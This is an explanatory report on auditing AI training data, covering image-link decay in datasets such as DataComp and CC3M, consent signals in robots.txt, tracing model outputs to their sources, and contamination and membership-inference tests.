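An image that fails to download may be gone, or the server may have refused to send it to a program. Oh and colleagues give the clearest breakdown. Of their 371.8 million attempts, about 89 million failed. In 23.6 million cases the server had nothing at the address, and in 10.9 million the domain lookup failed. Together these make up 9.3% of all attempts, and most are probably dead links. Another 24 million attempts ended in a refusal, so many of those pictures presumably still exist. The remaining 30 million or so failed for other reasons, which could include slow connections. By this count, between 76% and 91% of the addresses may still have led to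 a picture in April 2026.

The choice of downloading program can affect the number of refusals. Carlini and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the requests they logged for such datasets came from one program, img2dataset, which identified itself as a version of Firefox from February 2020. A site's bot filter could easily flag a browser that old. Oh and colleagues used the same program. Hong and colleagues add that it ignores robots.txt but skips pictures that are individually tagged against crawling. The links to those pictures still work, but the owners have opted out.

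A team's own requirements can shrink a dataset much further. Oh and colleagues got a usable image from only 39.6% of the addresses they tried, but this is a poor measure of link rot because they rejected 129.8 million pictures whose shorter side was under 256 pixels. An auditor comparing two teams' copies of DataComp needs to know about such settings, which can remove more images than decay does. The auditor also needs to know whether faces were blurred. CommonPool's download script blurs them by default, but users can turn this off, so two people who download the same picture on the same day may train on different versions of it.

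A successful download isn't always the right picture, either. A server can send an error page under the name of an image file, or a placeholder picture that reads "image no longer available". In *Theia*, Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) recovered 100,000 photographs from Incidents1M, a list of disaster pictures, using a downloader they built to reject incomplete files and disguised error pages. Checking that a file is complete won't catch a placeholder, because the placeholder is itself a complete image file. The 76% for DataComp therefore includes an unknown number of soft 404s.

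### Lapsed domains and changed pictures

Carlini and colleagues measured two kinds of decay that a simple count of downloads can miss. They first looked up every domain in ten datasets, in May and August 2022, to find out how many of the pictures were on domains that had expired:

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% |
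| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% |
| CC12M | 2021 | 1.19% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% |

The last three LAION sets are parts of LAION-5B. The three oldest datasets are lists of faces, mostly of celebrities, and they had lost the most domains. Age doesn't fully explain the losses, though, since COYO-700M had a higher share of expired domains than CC3M despite being four years newer. Its makers took nearly a year to collect it, and some of its domains had already expired on the day they released it.

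Expired domains account for only a small part of the missing images, most of which were on sites that still existed. About 1% of CC3M's images were on expired domains in 2022, and 12% were unavailable the next year. The share was similar in the 2026 download of DataComp, where failed domain lookups made up about an eighth of failures.

Carlini and colleagues then checked how many of the surviving pictures had changed. They compared the original files from a 2018 download of CC3M with their own download from 2023. Of the 2.9 million pictures still online, only 1.1 million had the same cryptographic hash as the original, and the other 1.8 million had changed in some way. An auditor who accepted only exact matches would keep a third of the original dataset.

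The rest may still have been usable, since resizing or re-encoding a picture is enough to change its hash. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many of the 1.8 million changes were harmless in this way. They searched for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and found one clear case in CC3M. The new owner's server answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. Anyone downloading CC3M after that would have received the advertisement with the original captions attached.

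For LAION-400M, the team did not have the original picture files, only numerical summaries of the pictures produced by an AI model. They counted a picture as changed if the similarity between its old and new summaries was below 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. By this measure, 175 million of the 408 million pictures had changed between November 2021 and April 2022, and 183 million by August 2022.

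These numbers probably overstate how much the pictures really changed. They would mean that 43% of the pictures changed in the first five months and only another 2% in the next four. It seems more likely that most of the 175 million result from a one-off difference between the original download and the later ones, perhaps in how each resized the pictures. The additional 8 million may be closer to the true rate of change over four months, though some of those changes could be trivial too.

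People also download these datasets often, which creates more versions. Carlini and colleagues detected at least 29 downloads of CC3M a month in 2022 and 2023, at least four years after its release. Downloading such datasets took users anywhere from hours to several weeks, so even a single copy can mix pictures from different dates.

### Whether the missing images are a random sample

If losses were random, a 76% copy would be a smaller version of the original with the same mix of subjects. The available evidence suggests this is roughly true for broad characteristics. Hong and colleagues compared CommonPool images they could download with those they couldn't, and found only slight differences in image size, the presence of faces, quality scores and personal data in the captions.

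The counts from Lee and colleagues allow a rough comparison by language. In the medium version of CommonPool, 75.7% of the images with English captions were accessible, compared with 77.8% of all the others, calculated by subtracting the English counts from the totals. The gap is even narrower in the small version. Images with English captions do not seem to have survived any better than the rest, but this comparison reveals little about individual languages. If images with Swahili captions had vanished twice as fast as average, the combined figure for all languages except English would barely change.

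None of these teams reports losses by topic, country or social group. A more detailed breakdown could well show larger differences, partly because pictures on the same site often disappear together. About 45% of the accessible English images in the medium version of CommonPool came from 50 domains, an average of some 430,000 each. If one of those domains starts to refuse bots, hundreds of thousands of pictures drop out at once, and they may well have a subject in common. A photographer may also keep all of their work on one personal site. If that site closes, the overall survival rate doesn't help an auditor who is interested in that photographer.

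The losses in CityPulse also show some signs of clustering. The dataset averages nearly 12 photographs per location. If each photograph had an independent 50% chance of surviving, more than 99% of locations with 12 photographs would have kept at least two. Tan describes the losses as scattered, but only 88.5% of locations kept two or more. Part of the shortfall may come from locations that started with few photographs.

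Some researchers replace missing images with others from the same list, which hides the losses without correcting any imbalance. Giano and colleagues drew a new address whenever a download failed, until they had exactly 100,000 pictures. They do not report the failure rate. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar method for collecting 10,000 working examples from the reissued LAION dataset.

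Suppose a list has 600 pictures from online shops and 400 from personal blogs, and 95% of the shop pictures survive but only half of the blog pictures do. That leaves 570 from shops and 200 from blogs, so the blogs' share falls from 40% to 26%. Drawing more working addresses from a longer list of the same kind would bring the total back to 1,000, but blogs would still make up only 26%. The change in share matters most to researchers who want to draw conclusions about the original dataset, as auditors usually do, and less to Giano and colleagues, who mainly needed plenty of disaster pictures.

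Web archives can supply only some of the missing images. Hong and colleagues looked up a sample of the failed addresses and found Wayback Machine records for 21.3% of them. If that rate holds for all the missing images, archives could raise the available share of CommonPool from 77% to about 82% at most. The gain would be smaller in practice, since a record doesn't guarantee a usable image from the right date. Common Crawl rarely helps because it collects mainly HTML.

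### What incomplete copies do to trained models

Most of the evidence on this comes from CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. Researchers often test such models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by having the model choose the right label for each picture without training on the labels.

Chou and Alam trained CLIP models on their incomplete copies of DataComp, and the models' scores did not match those DataComp's makers had published. They attribute the difference to the missing images, which is plausible because a model trained on fewer images sees less variety and more repetition. DataComp's rules fix the total number of images a model sees in training, counting repeats, at 128 million for the medium size. Chou and Alam had 12.3 million images, so their model saw each one about 10.4 times, compared with about 9.2 times for the full subset. But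 they had also modified the training software, which could also explain the difference.

A larger experiment suggests that random losses of this size do little harm to average scores. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained one CLIP model on LAION-400M and another on 400 million pairs drawn at random from LAION's English set of 2.3 billion. They found no significant difference between the two models. Overall performance seems not to depend much on which 400 million pairs a model is trained on, as long as they come from the same kind of source.

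The same team also moved its smaller models from 400 million pairs to the full 2.3 billion without training them for longer, and performance stayed the same or got worse. The larger dataset clearly helped only in the longest training runs, of 34 billion examples. So losing a fifth of a very large dataset is unlikely to matter much for a small model with a short training run. It is more likely to reduce performance in a long run, because the model has already seen each remaining picture many times.

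Chun and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They trained a model on an incomplete copy of DataComp-1B, and it scored 74.6% on ImageNet, compared with 73.5% for an existing CLIP model that had seen the same number of examples. The two models used different training methods, so the missing images may still have lowered accuracy, but by less than the better method raised it.

Incomplete copies are a bigger problem when the differences between models are small. In Chou and Alam's main comparison, the best and worst of three designs were 1.3 percentage points apart on ImageNet. That comparison is fair because all three were trained on the same copy. If another team trained a fourth design on a copy from 2026 and compared it with the published scores, it couldn't tell whether a one-point difference came from the design or the data. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* sensibly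 uses the stored copies from 2021, but warns that gaps in those copies may still cause minor differences from models trained on the complete sets.

Average scores are also the wrong test for many audits. An auditor might think that ten particular pictures in DataComp explain a model's strange output. If each picture has an independent 76% chance of still being available, the chance of getting all ten is only about 6%. A model trained on the incomplete copy might do as well on ImageNet as the original model and still never produce the strange output.

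### Rebuilding text corpora from stored crawls

Text corpora built from Common Crawl avoid most of these problems. Someone rebuilding a corpus from a 2021 crawl can read the same bytes in the WARC files as its makers did, even if every page has since vanished from the live web. The difficulty is repeating the makers' processing of those bytes.

FineWeb is a good case to consider because its code is public. Anyone can also download the finished corpus, so an auditor would rebuild it mainly to check its makers' description of the filters or to recover the pages that the filters rejected. Rerunning the code on the same crawls should give a very similar corpus, but several things could prevent an exact match:

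- **The extractor.** A newer version of trafilatura might keep a line that the old one dropped. That could be enough to push a page over the limit for one of the quality filters.
- **The blocklist.** If the list of adult sites has changed since FineWeb's makers used it, a rebuild with the current version would remove different pages.
- **Near-duplicates.** FineWeb's method catches 77% of pairs that share 75% of their five-word runs. A rebuild with different hash functions would reach the opposite verdict on about 35% of such pairs (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).
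- **The surviving copy.** If the crème brûlée recipe had appeared on 11 sites, a rebuild that chose among the duplicates at random again would keep the same site's copy only one time in 11.

An auditor can avoid all four by using the original versions of the software and lists, and the same settings for every random choice. This is much easier if the corpus's makers recorded them at the time. Otherwise, the rebuilt corpus may be good enough for studying what kinds of text a model learned from, but an auditor could easily misidentify which site supplied a particular paragraph.

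Later removals cause a different kind of mismatch. Common Crawl has hidden some pages from its index at publishers' request. A rebuild that finds pages through the index will miss them, but one that reads whole WARC files will include them unless Common Crawl one day deletes the captures themselves.

If the developer has not said which crawls and filters it used, secrecy is again the main obstacle. An outsider could build a plausible corpus from the same public files but could not check how closely it resembled the developer's.

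## Audits of where training data came from and on what terms

An auditor who has recovered a picture or a paragraph still has to find out where it came from and whether anyone had permission to copy it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose that developers record at least the source of each part of a training corpus, how they collected it, and its licence and restrictions. Without such a record, the auditor has to piece this information together from the web.

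Suppose a florist's blog showed a photographer's picture of a wedding, and a dataset's makers copied it in March 2021. The auditor needs five things, all of which may have changed since then:

| What the auditor needs | Where to look | What may have happened since |
|---|---|---|
| The page that showed the picture | The florist's blog | The florist closed the blog |
| The owner | A credit on the page or inside the image file | A redesign removed the credit |
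| The licence | The photographer's site | The photographer switched from a free licence to a paid one |
| The terms of service | The blog platform's legal pages | The platform published new terms |
| The robots.txt file | The server that sent the picture | The server's owner added rules against AI crawlers |

Terms and robots.txt files are especially prone to content drift because a site normally puts each new version at the same address as the old one.

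### Copyright notices and terms of service in CommonPool

Lee and colleagues looked for signs of ownership in the English-captioned pictures of CommonPool. They searched the captions, text visible in the pictures, and the copyright field that cameras and editing software can store inside an image file. In the medium version of the dataset, they found copyright notices for 1.22 million of the 47.7 million pictures they could still download, or about 2.6%. The full dataset is 100 times larger, so they estimate it has at least 122 million such pictures.

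That estimate leaves out pictures that no longer load. If notices were equally common among those, the total would be about 160 million. The estimate also leaves out watermarks, which the team found by eye in 106 of 955 random pictures (11%) but could not detect reliably with software. However, not every copyright notice forbids reuse, and the search also matched Creative Commons licences, which permit some kinds of reuse.

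More than 90% of the notices appeared only in the picture files. When link rot makes a picture unavailable, its caption stays in the published list, but any notice inside the file is lost, along with the evidence it gave of who owned the picture.

Lee and colleagues also read the terms of service of the 50 domains that supplied the most pictures. About 60% of the pictures from these domains came from domains whose terms forbid scraping, and a third came from domains that limit use to personal, research or non-commercial purposes. The 50 domains supplied about 45% of the accessible English-captioned pictures, so roughly 27% of all such pictures came from these domains that forbid scraping. Nobody checked the terms of the thousands of smaller sites that supplied the rest.

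The team apparently read the terms as they stood in 2025, but the pages in CommonPool came from crawls made between 2014 and 2022. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence of what CommonPool's makers had permission to do. It is better evidence of what people who download the dataset now have permission to do, since they have to scrape the same sites again under the current terms.

### A picture's address without its page

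A florist's blog might store its pictures on Amazon's servers. CommonPool, like LAION-5B, would then list each picture's address at Amazon but not the address of the blog post. An auditor can't learn from amazonaws.com's terms what the florist or the photographer allowed. About 46% of the pictures from the top 50 domains came from companies that deliver or host other people's content. Mainly for this reason, Lee and colleagues could not assign a licence to 46.9% of the pictures from these domains.

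The missing page may still exist in an archive. CommonPool's makers took the image URLs from pages in Common Crawl, so an auditor could search the old WARC files for a page containing a given URL. But the dataset doesn't identify the crawl, so the auditor might have to search eight years of crawls and might find several pages that used the same image. Lee and colleagues recommend that future datasets include the page's URL, which would have added only one column to CommonPool.

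The gap also complicates the evidence from robots.txt. Lee and colleagues checked the robots.txt files on the picture servers of the top 50 domains. Of the pictures on servers that returned such a file, 28% were on servers that now block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, completely. The team suspects that the owners added these rules after Common Crawl's visit. That may be right, but the rules could also have been there already, because Common Crawl fetched the page and not the picture, and so needed access only to the page's site.

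### Personal data from unknown uploaders

In a 0.1% sample of CommonPool, Hong and colleagues found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, along with 168 résumés that they could match to real people online. They estimate that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. They also estimate that the dataset's face-blurring tool misses faces in at least 100 million pictures, although most of those faces are small.

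It matters who put these documents online, because someone who posts a résumé to find a job has chosen to make it public, while someone whose résumé was copied by a stranger may not have. The addresses seldom show who posted a document. Of the 168 résumés, 134 came from image servers belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, and the Wayback Machine had records for only 70 of the addresses. In one case the team traced a military document containing a US social security number to a social media account in the person's own name. CommonPool also had the document from another image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have kept it out of the dataset.

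Hong and colleagues also found that specsserver.com, which supplied 0.4% of CommonPool, now shows visitors a login screen. If the screen was already there when the dataset's makers downloaded the pictures, they may have taken material that was never meant for the public. If the owner added it later, the makers copied from an open site. The pictures' addresses must have worked without a password at the time, but only a dated capture of the site could show whether visitors saw a login screen then.

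### How sites' rules have changed

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers, published the first large study of how these rules change over time, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). The study covered 14,000 domains that had supplied text to C4 and two similar corpora, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The researchers collected monthly Wayback Machine captures of each domain's home page, robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

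In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in these corpora came from domains that completely blocked at least one of the crawlers in the study. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, it had risen from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Because a domain counts as restricted even if it blocks only one organisation, these figures overstate the restrictions on any particular crawler. Domains that blocked OpenAI accounted for 25.9% of the tokens from C4's largest sources, while those that blocked Common Crawl accounted for 13.3%.

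Longpre and colleagues left out domains that the Wayback Machine did not have. About 80% of C4's largest sources seemed to have no terms of service in 2016, but they warn that this figure may be too high because a missing capture can make it look as if a site had no rules.

They also found that a site's robots.txt and terms often disagree. Some sites forbade crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt file. Another 4.5% blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic said were not its crawlers, but did not block its actual crawler, ClaudeBot. Anthropic could have obeyed those robots.txt files and still copied pages against the owners' wishes, so an auditor needs old versions of both the robots.txt files and the terms.

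In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) used the dated robots.txt files that Common Crawl keeps to follow the million most visited websites. In 2025, 10.6% of these sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and 9.5% blocked CCBot. Common Crawl's record is incomplete, as each crawl had a valid file for about 409,000 of the sites on average, while about 556,000 had one when the researchers checked in September 2025.

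### Reading today's rules back into the past

These studies can be used to estimate the error an auditor would make by assuming that a site's current rules already applied when a crawler copied it. C4 came from a crawl in April 2019. An auditor who applied the rules of April 2024 would conclude that about 5% of its tokens came from sites that blocked AI-related crawlers. Even under the rules of mid-2023, the figure would be only about 1%, so at least four-fifths of the apparent violations would probably be false.

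The error is larger for FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled addresses on popular sites from each crawl since 2015. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those pages. Common Crawl's policy is to obey robots.txt, and two studies in 2025 found that it did. Almost all of these pages were therefore probably open to crawling when Common Crawl copied them, and an auditor relying on the current robots.txt files would wrongly report violations for a fifth of the sample.

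The crawler named in a robots.txt rule can help date the rule. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, so a rule blocking it is unlikely to be much older. Nearly half of the CommonPool pictures for which Lee and colleagues could check robots.txt were on servers that block GPTBot. The dataset's makers released CommonPool in April 2023, so these rules are very unlikely to have applied when they downloaded the pictures.

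The mistake can also favour the developer. The Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. An auditor who assumed that this permission had always existed would excuse any copying from before the agreement. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that an owner's stated preferences can also be lost by accident when a page redirects.

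A site's current rule may not reflect a decision by its owner. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. Depending on the country, between 0.7% and 3.8% of sites opted out of AI training. In the Czech Republic, 78% of these opt-outs came from one template, written by the online-shop platform Shoptet. Archived copies show that the opt-out appeared on 23 of 25 sampled Shoptet shops between mid-August and mid-September 2026. An auditor who assumed the current files already applied in July would wrongly conclude that thousands of shopkeepers had refused AI training, when most had probably never touched the setting. It is still unsettled whether such a default legally counts as the owner's choice.

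Lawenda also found a bias in studies that take their list of sites from Common Crawl. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, 4.3% of the reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.9% of those on Common Crawl's list. Sites that block CCBot rarely appear on the list, so the list misses about a third of the opt-outs.

An auditor can avoid these mistakes by comparing captures of the rules from shortly before and after the copying date. For data from Common Crawl, the robots.txt file that its crawler saved at the time is better evidence.

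### Tracing a model's answers to stored text

An auditor may also start from a model's answer and look for its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's (Ai2) open Olmo models. The tool searches the models' complete training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens, for phrases that also appear in the answer, in about four and a half seconds.

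The tool can work this fast because of an index called infini-gram, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. If the corpus were just "peanut butter and jam", the sorted list would be:

- and jam
- butter and jam
- jam
- peanut butter and jam

A search for "butter and honey" finds no exact match, but the phrase would belong just before "butter and jam" in the list. The longest match always begins at one of the two entries next to that point, so the program only has to check those two to find "butter and". Doubling the size of the corpus adds about one step to the search.

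OLMoTrace runs this search from every token in the answer. It discards matches that lie inside longer ones or cross sentence boundaries, then keeps the phrases least likely to occur by chance. To estimate that chance, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each phrase, which favours long phrases with unusual words. It keeps 23 phrases from an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in a test, and retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase.

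A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't prove the model learned the phrase from the matching document. If more than ten documents contain the phrase, the tool picks ten at random. Deduplication may also have left the text under the wrong site's address.

Failing to find a match proves less, because the model may have reworded its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code with renamed variables and functions. The score was the average of 1 divided by the true source's rank in the results. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method, because each new name breaks up the matching text.

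This kind of search requires a snapshot of the training data. If a dataset lists web addresses instead of storing the content, an auditor could index only the captions and whatever content still downloads. If the developer has not disclosed the corpus, only the developer can build the index. Searching the live web is a poor substitute. Google's Gemini app can show search results similar to its answers, but Liu and colleagues note that these results change constantly and are not the model's training data.

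An OLMoTrace match is still valid if the source page has disappeared, because the text is in the corpus. Users can read up to 500 tokens of the matched document and, for most web documents, see the original address. In one example, a model's output includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool finds the same words in a training document. To judge whether that document is reliable, a user needs the page itself, with its author, date and links. If the page has changed, the user may wrongly conclude that the tool made a mistake. FineWeb's entries identify the original capture, but a user who has only an address depends on web archives.

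Indexes can also preserve text that someone has removed from the corpus. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) introduces a compressed index from which a program can reconstruct the original text. This is convenient for auditors, but a publisher who wants an article deleted would also have to ask for its removal from the index.

### Training data that other models wrote or chose

Some training text never had a web page because another model wrote it. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduces ModSleuth, an AI system that traces how models depend on other models and datasets. It reads a model's papers, dataset descriptions and code, lists the other models and datasets involved, and then does the same for each of those. The researchers applied it to four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from Ai2, Nemotron 3 Super from Nvidia, and SmolLM3 from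 Hugging Face. It found 1,060 dependencies that a second AI model confirmed against the cited evidence, and some chains were eight steps long. The true number is probably higher, since the system can find only what developers have published.

DR Tulu's main paper attributes the model's training data to OpenAI models, but an appendix mentions examples from ScholarQA, another Ai2 system, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. An auditor can trace these examples back to Claude but no further, even with a perfect archive of the web, because Anthropic has not published Claude's training data. Hohensinner and colleagues describe this as a second layer of unknown sources.

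Models can also influence a dataset without writing any of it. SmolLM3 was trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Meta's Llama 3 graded sample pages for educational value, and a smaller program trained on those grades chose which pages to keep. The text still came from real pages, so an auditor can look for their owners and terms in the usual way, but needs the grades to explain why a particular page was included. Llama 3's licence forbids using its output to improve other companies' language models. Adhikesaven and colleagues consider it an open question whether this restriction covers the grades.

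Rewriting code can also obscure its source. For Olmo 3, Ai2 used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to rewrite some of the code in the training data. A search of the finished corpus will find the rewritten code but may miss the original, as in the test with renamed variables. Unless the entry also gives the original's address, the auditor may be unable to identify the original's author or licence.

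The records of these dependencies can decay too. One of the datasets for Nemotron 3 Super contains placeholders for material from two other collections, which users have to run a script to fetch. If either collection disappears or changes, they can no longer rebuild the dataset exactly, just as with a list of image addresses. Good records also let developers act on what they find. Ai2 took a set of reasoning examples that several models had helped write and kept only those that Llama had not, which was possible only because someone had recorded which model wrote each example.

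## Tests of whether a model has seen a given text

A contamination check tests whether a model learned from a copy of a test question, whereas output-tracing tools search for the source of a model's answer. The most direct way to check for contamination is to search the training data.

### Searching for test questions

A search for a whole question would miss a copy with one corrected typo, so most checks look for shorter runs of matching text. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) summarises the rules developers have used. For GPT-3, OpenAI treated a test item as contaminated if it shared any run of 13 words with the training data. For PaLM, Google required 70% of the item's eight-word runs to appear in its training data.

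*Infini-gram mini* grades a question by the share of its 50-character strings, one starting at each word, that appear anywhere in the corpus. Questions below 20% count as clean, those at 80% or above as dirty, and the rest as suspicious. A question with 40 strings, ten of them in the corpus, scores 25% and is suspicious, even if the ten matches come from ten unrelated pages.

A match doesn't prove that the answer leaked. The GPT-3 rule flagged over 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension tests, which include long passages. A model may well have learned from a passage without seeing the questions about it.

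To check for leaked test questions when a model's training data is undisclosed, Li and colleagues used Bing to search the live web for each question together with its correct answer. They then checked whether the addresses of the matching pages were in Common Crawl's index. They counted 45.8% of the questions in C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, as leaked, and 29.1% of those in MMLU, a broad English exam. The figure was only 1.1% for Winogrande, whose questions people wrote from scratch.

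Decay can distort these figures in both directions. Bing can't find a page that has disappeared since the crawl, so some leaks go uncounted. Because the team checked only page addresses, a page that added the question after Common Crawl captured it still counts as a leak. The developer's quality filters may also have removed a page in Common Crawl before training.

Models scored up to 14% higher on the contaminated part of C-Eval, but hardly any higher on the contaminated part of MMLU.

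### What a failed search proves

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a test question leaked onto a page the developer copied. For an exam-based test this is a plausible starting point, given the figure for MMLU. The auditor searches a collection that covers a share *c* of the relevant pages and finds nothing. If the question did leak, the search had a 1 − *c* chance of missing it. If it didn't, the search was certain to find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the remaining chance of a leak is:

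0.3 × (1 − *c*) / [0.3 × (1 − *c*) + 0.7]

The Wayback Machine had 72% of Pew's addresses, and with that coverage the chance falls to 0.084/0.784, or about 11%. With 46% coverage, the estimate for the German university crawls, it falls only to 0.162/0.862, or about 19%.

This assumes that a page with a leaked question is as likely to be in the collection as any other page. That is doubtful, because exam questions tend to leak onto forums and question banks, and archives have trouble with sites that require a login. If the collection covers only 20% of the pages where leaks occur, the auditor learns very little from a failed search, which still leaves a 26% chance that the question leaked.

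The calculation also assumes that the question leaked onto only one page. If it leaked onto three pages and the collection covers each independently with a 72% chance, the search would miss all three only about 2% of the time, and the chance of a leak after a search that found nothing would be under 1%. Real copies are rarely that independent. Li and colleagues found that the leaks from one test, HellaSwag, were concentrated on a few domains, so an archive without one of those domains would lack every copy on it.

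### How a membership test works

A membership test does not require a copy of the corpus. It relies on the fact that training makes a model better at predicting the texts it was trained on.

The auditor first runs the text through the model and records the probability the model gives each token, based on the tokens before it. Auditors usually summarize these probabilities as perplexity, which is 1 divided by their geometric mean. If a text has four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its perplexity is about 2.8, meaning the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity is a sign that the text was in the training data.

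A model may also assign a text high probability just because the text is easy to predict. Any good model can predict most of "preheat the oven to 180 degrees" without having been trained on that particular recipe. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to correct for this. An auditor can subtract a second model's score for the same text, or compare the text's score with those of slightly reworded versions. Another method, Min-K%, averages the scores of only the least predictable tokens.

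Even a corrected score is hard to interpret on its own, so the auditor also scores texts that were certainly not in the training data. Suppose the auditor scores 99 such recipes, and one of them shows at least as strong a sign of membership as the suspect recipe. The p-value is (1 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 2%. This means that if the suspect recipe was not in the training data, it had at most a 2% chance of ranking that high.

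That reasoning holds only if a suspect recipe that was not used in training would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. If the 99 recipes are harder to predict for some other reason, perhaps because they are newer or come from chattier blogs, the test will give a false positive. If some of the 99 were in the training data after all, they will score high too, and the test will tend to miss cases where the developer did use the suspect recipe.

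When a corpus is secret, an outsider can rarely be sure that an old web page was not in it. Researchers therefore often chose comparison texts published after the developer had finished training, but a test could then distinguish the two groups by their dates rather than by whether the model had seen them.

### Tests that detected dates

WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark for membership tests, takes its members (texts presumed to be in the training data) from Wikipedia articles about events before 2017. Its non-members come from articles about events after the start of 2023. A test could therefore separate the two groups by picking up on mentions of 2023 rather than by detecting whether a model was trained on the text.

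In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) checked this by building classifiers that did not use the model being tested. On WikiMIA, the best published membership test found 43.2% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. Searching only for dates in the text found 52.3% at the same error rate, and a classifier based on word counts found 94.7%. Similar "blind" methods beat the best published result on all eight benchmarks they examined, though sometimes only narrowly.

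Removing the gap in dates was hard. One benchmark compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, but the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term from one conference's template. Another used only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg, the online library that supplied them, had changed the format of its prefaces over the years, including the ending of some web addresses from .htm to .html. Using clues like these, the blind method found 55.1% of the members at a 1% error rate, compared with 18.8% for the best membership test.

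To compare members and non-members fairly, Duan and colleagues tested the Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, has an official held-out portion from the same sources. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. On Wikipedia articles, the best test reached only 0.579. When they replaced the held-out articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards, the same test on the same model reached 0.796.

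*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes an even simpler check, in which the researchers applied the tests to held-out Wikipedia articles and to Wikipedia articles from after 2023. Neither group had been in the training data, but the tests still distinguished between them.

Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the tests do so badly on a fair comparison. Developers usually train on each text only about once, so a single text leaves little trace. Web texts also overlap heavily, so a text the model has not seen can share many phrases with texts it has. In held-out Wikipedia articles, about a third of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data (the paper also gives 39%), compared with 14% in the newer articles.

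### Where the methods stand in 2026

WikiMIA is still in use. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) evaluates tests on both the original and an updated version with a later cutoff, but notes in a footnote that the update probably has the same flaw, because only the dates have changed. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a sensible correction for easy texts, a score that gives more weight to a correct prediction when the model was unsure what would come next. They report that average AUC improves by up to 3.5%, but part of the evidence comes from WikiMIA, so some of the gain could reflect better detection of dates.

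Differences in the kind of text can distort a test's results as badly as differences in date. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on real conversations between patients and doctors. They then ran a standard membership test on those conversations and on synthetic ones from ChatGPT that were not used in the fine-tuning. The test identified the synthetic ones as training data, probably because their simpler language is easier to predict.

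*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) presents the strongest recent approach. The method splits each document into chunks, calculates several membership scores for each chunk, and combines the scores using weights learned from a small set of documents whose membership in the training data is known. It then gives each chunk a p-value by comparing it with chunks from documents not used in training.

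The next step pools the chunks' p-values in a way designed to detect documents in which only a few passages left a trace. Each p-value *p* becomes cot(π*p*), which is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and very large when *p* is tiny. Suppose one of a paper's eight chunks has a p-value of 0.001 and the other seven have 0.5. The p-values average 0.44, which is unremarkable. The transformed values average about 40, which would correspond to a p-value of roughly 0.008 for the whole paper if the chunks were independent. They aren't, so the team instead ranks the paper's score against those of unused papers.

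The method separated scientific papers in the Pile's training set from the official held-out papers with an AUC of 75.5%, against 53.4% for perplexity alone. At a 1% error rate, it found 15.6% of the papers used in training, and perplexity found 4.2%. Most of the gain in AUC came from combining several scores, since a plain average did just as well on that measure. The special pooling mattered at the 1% error rate, where the plain average found only 7.4%.

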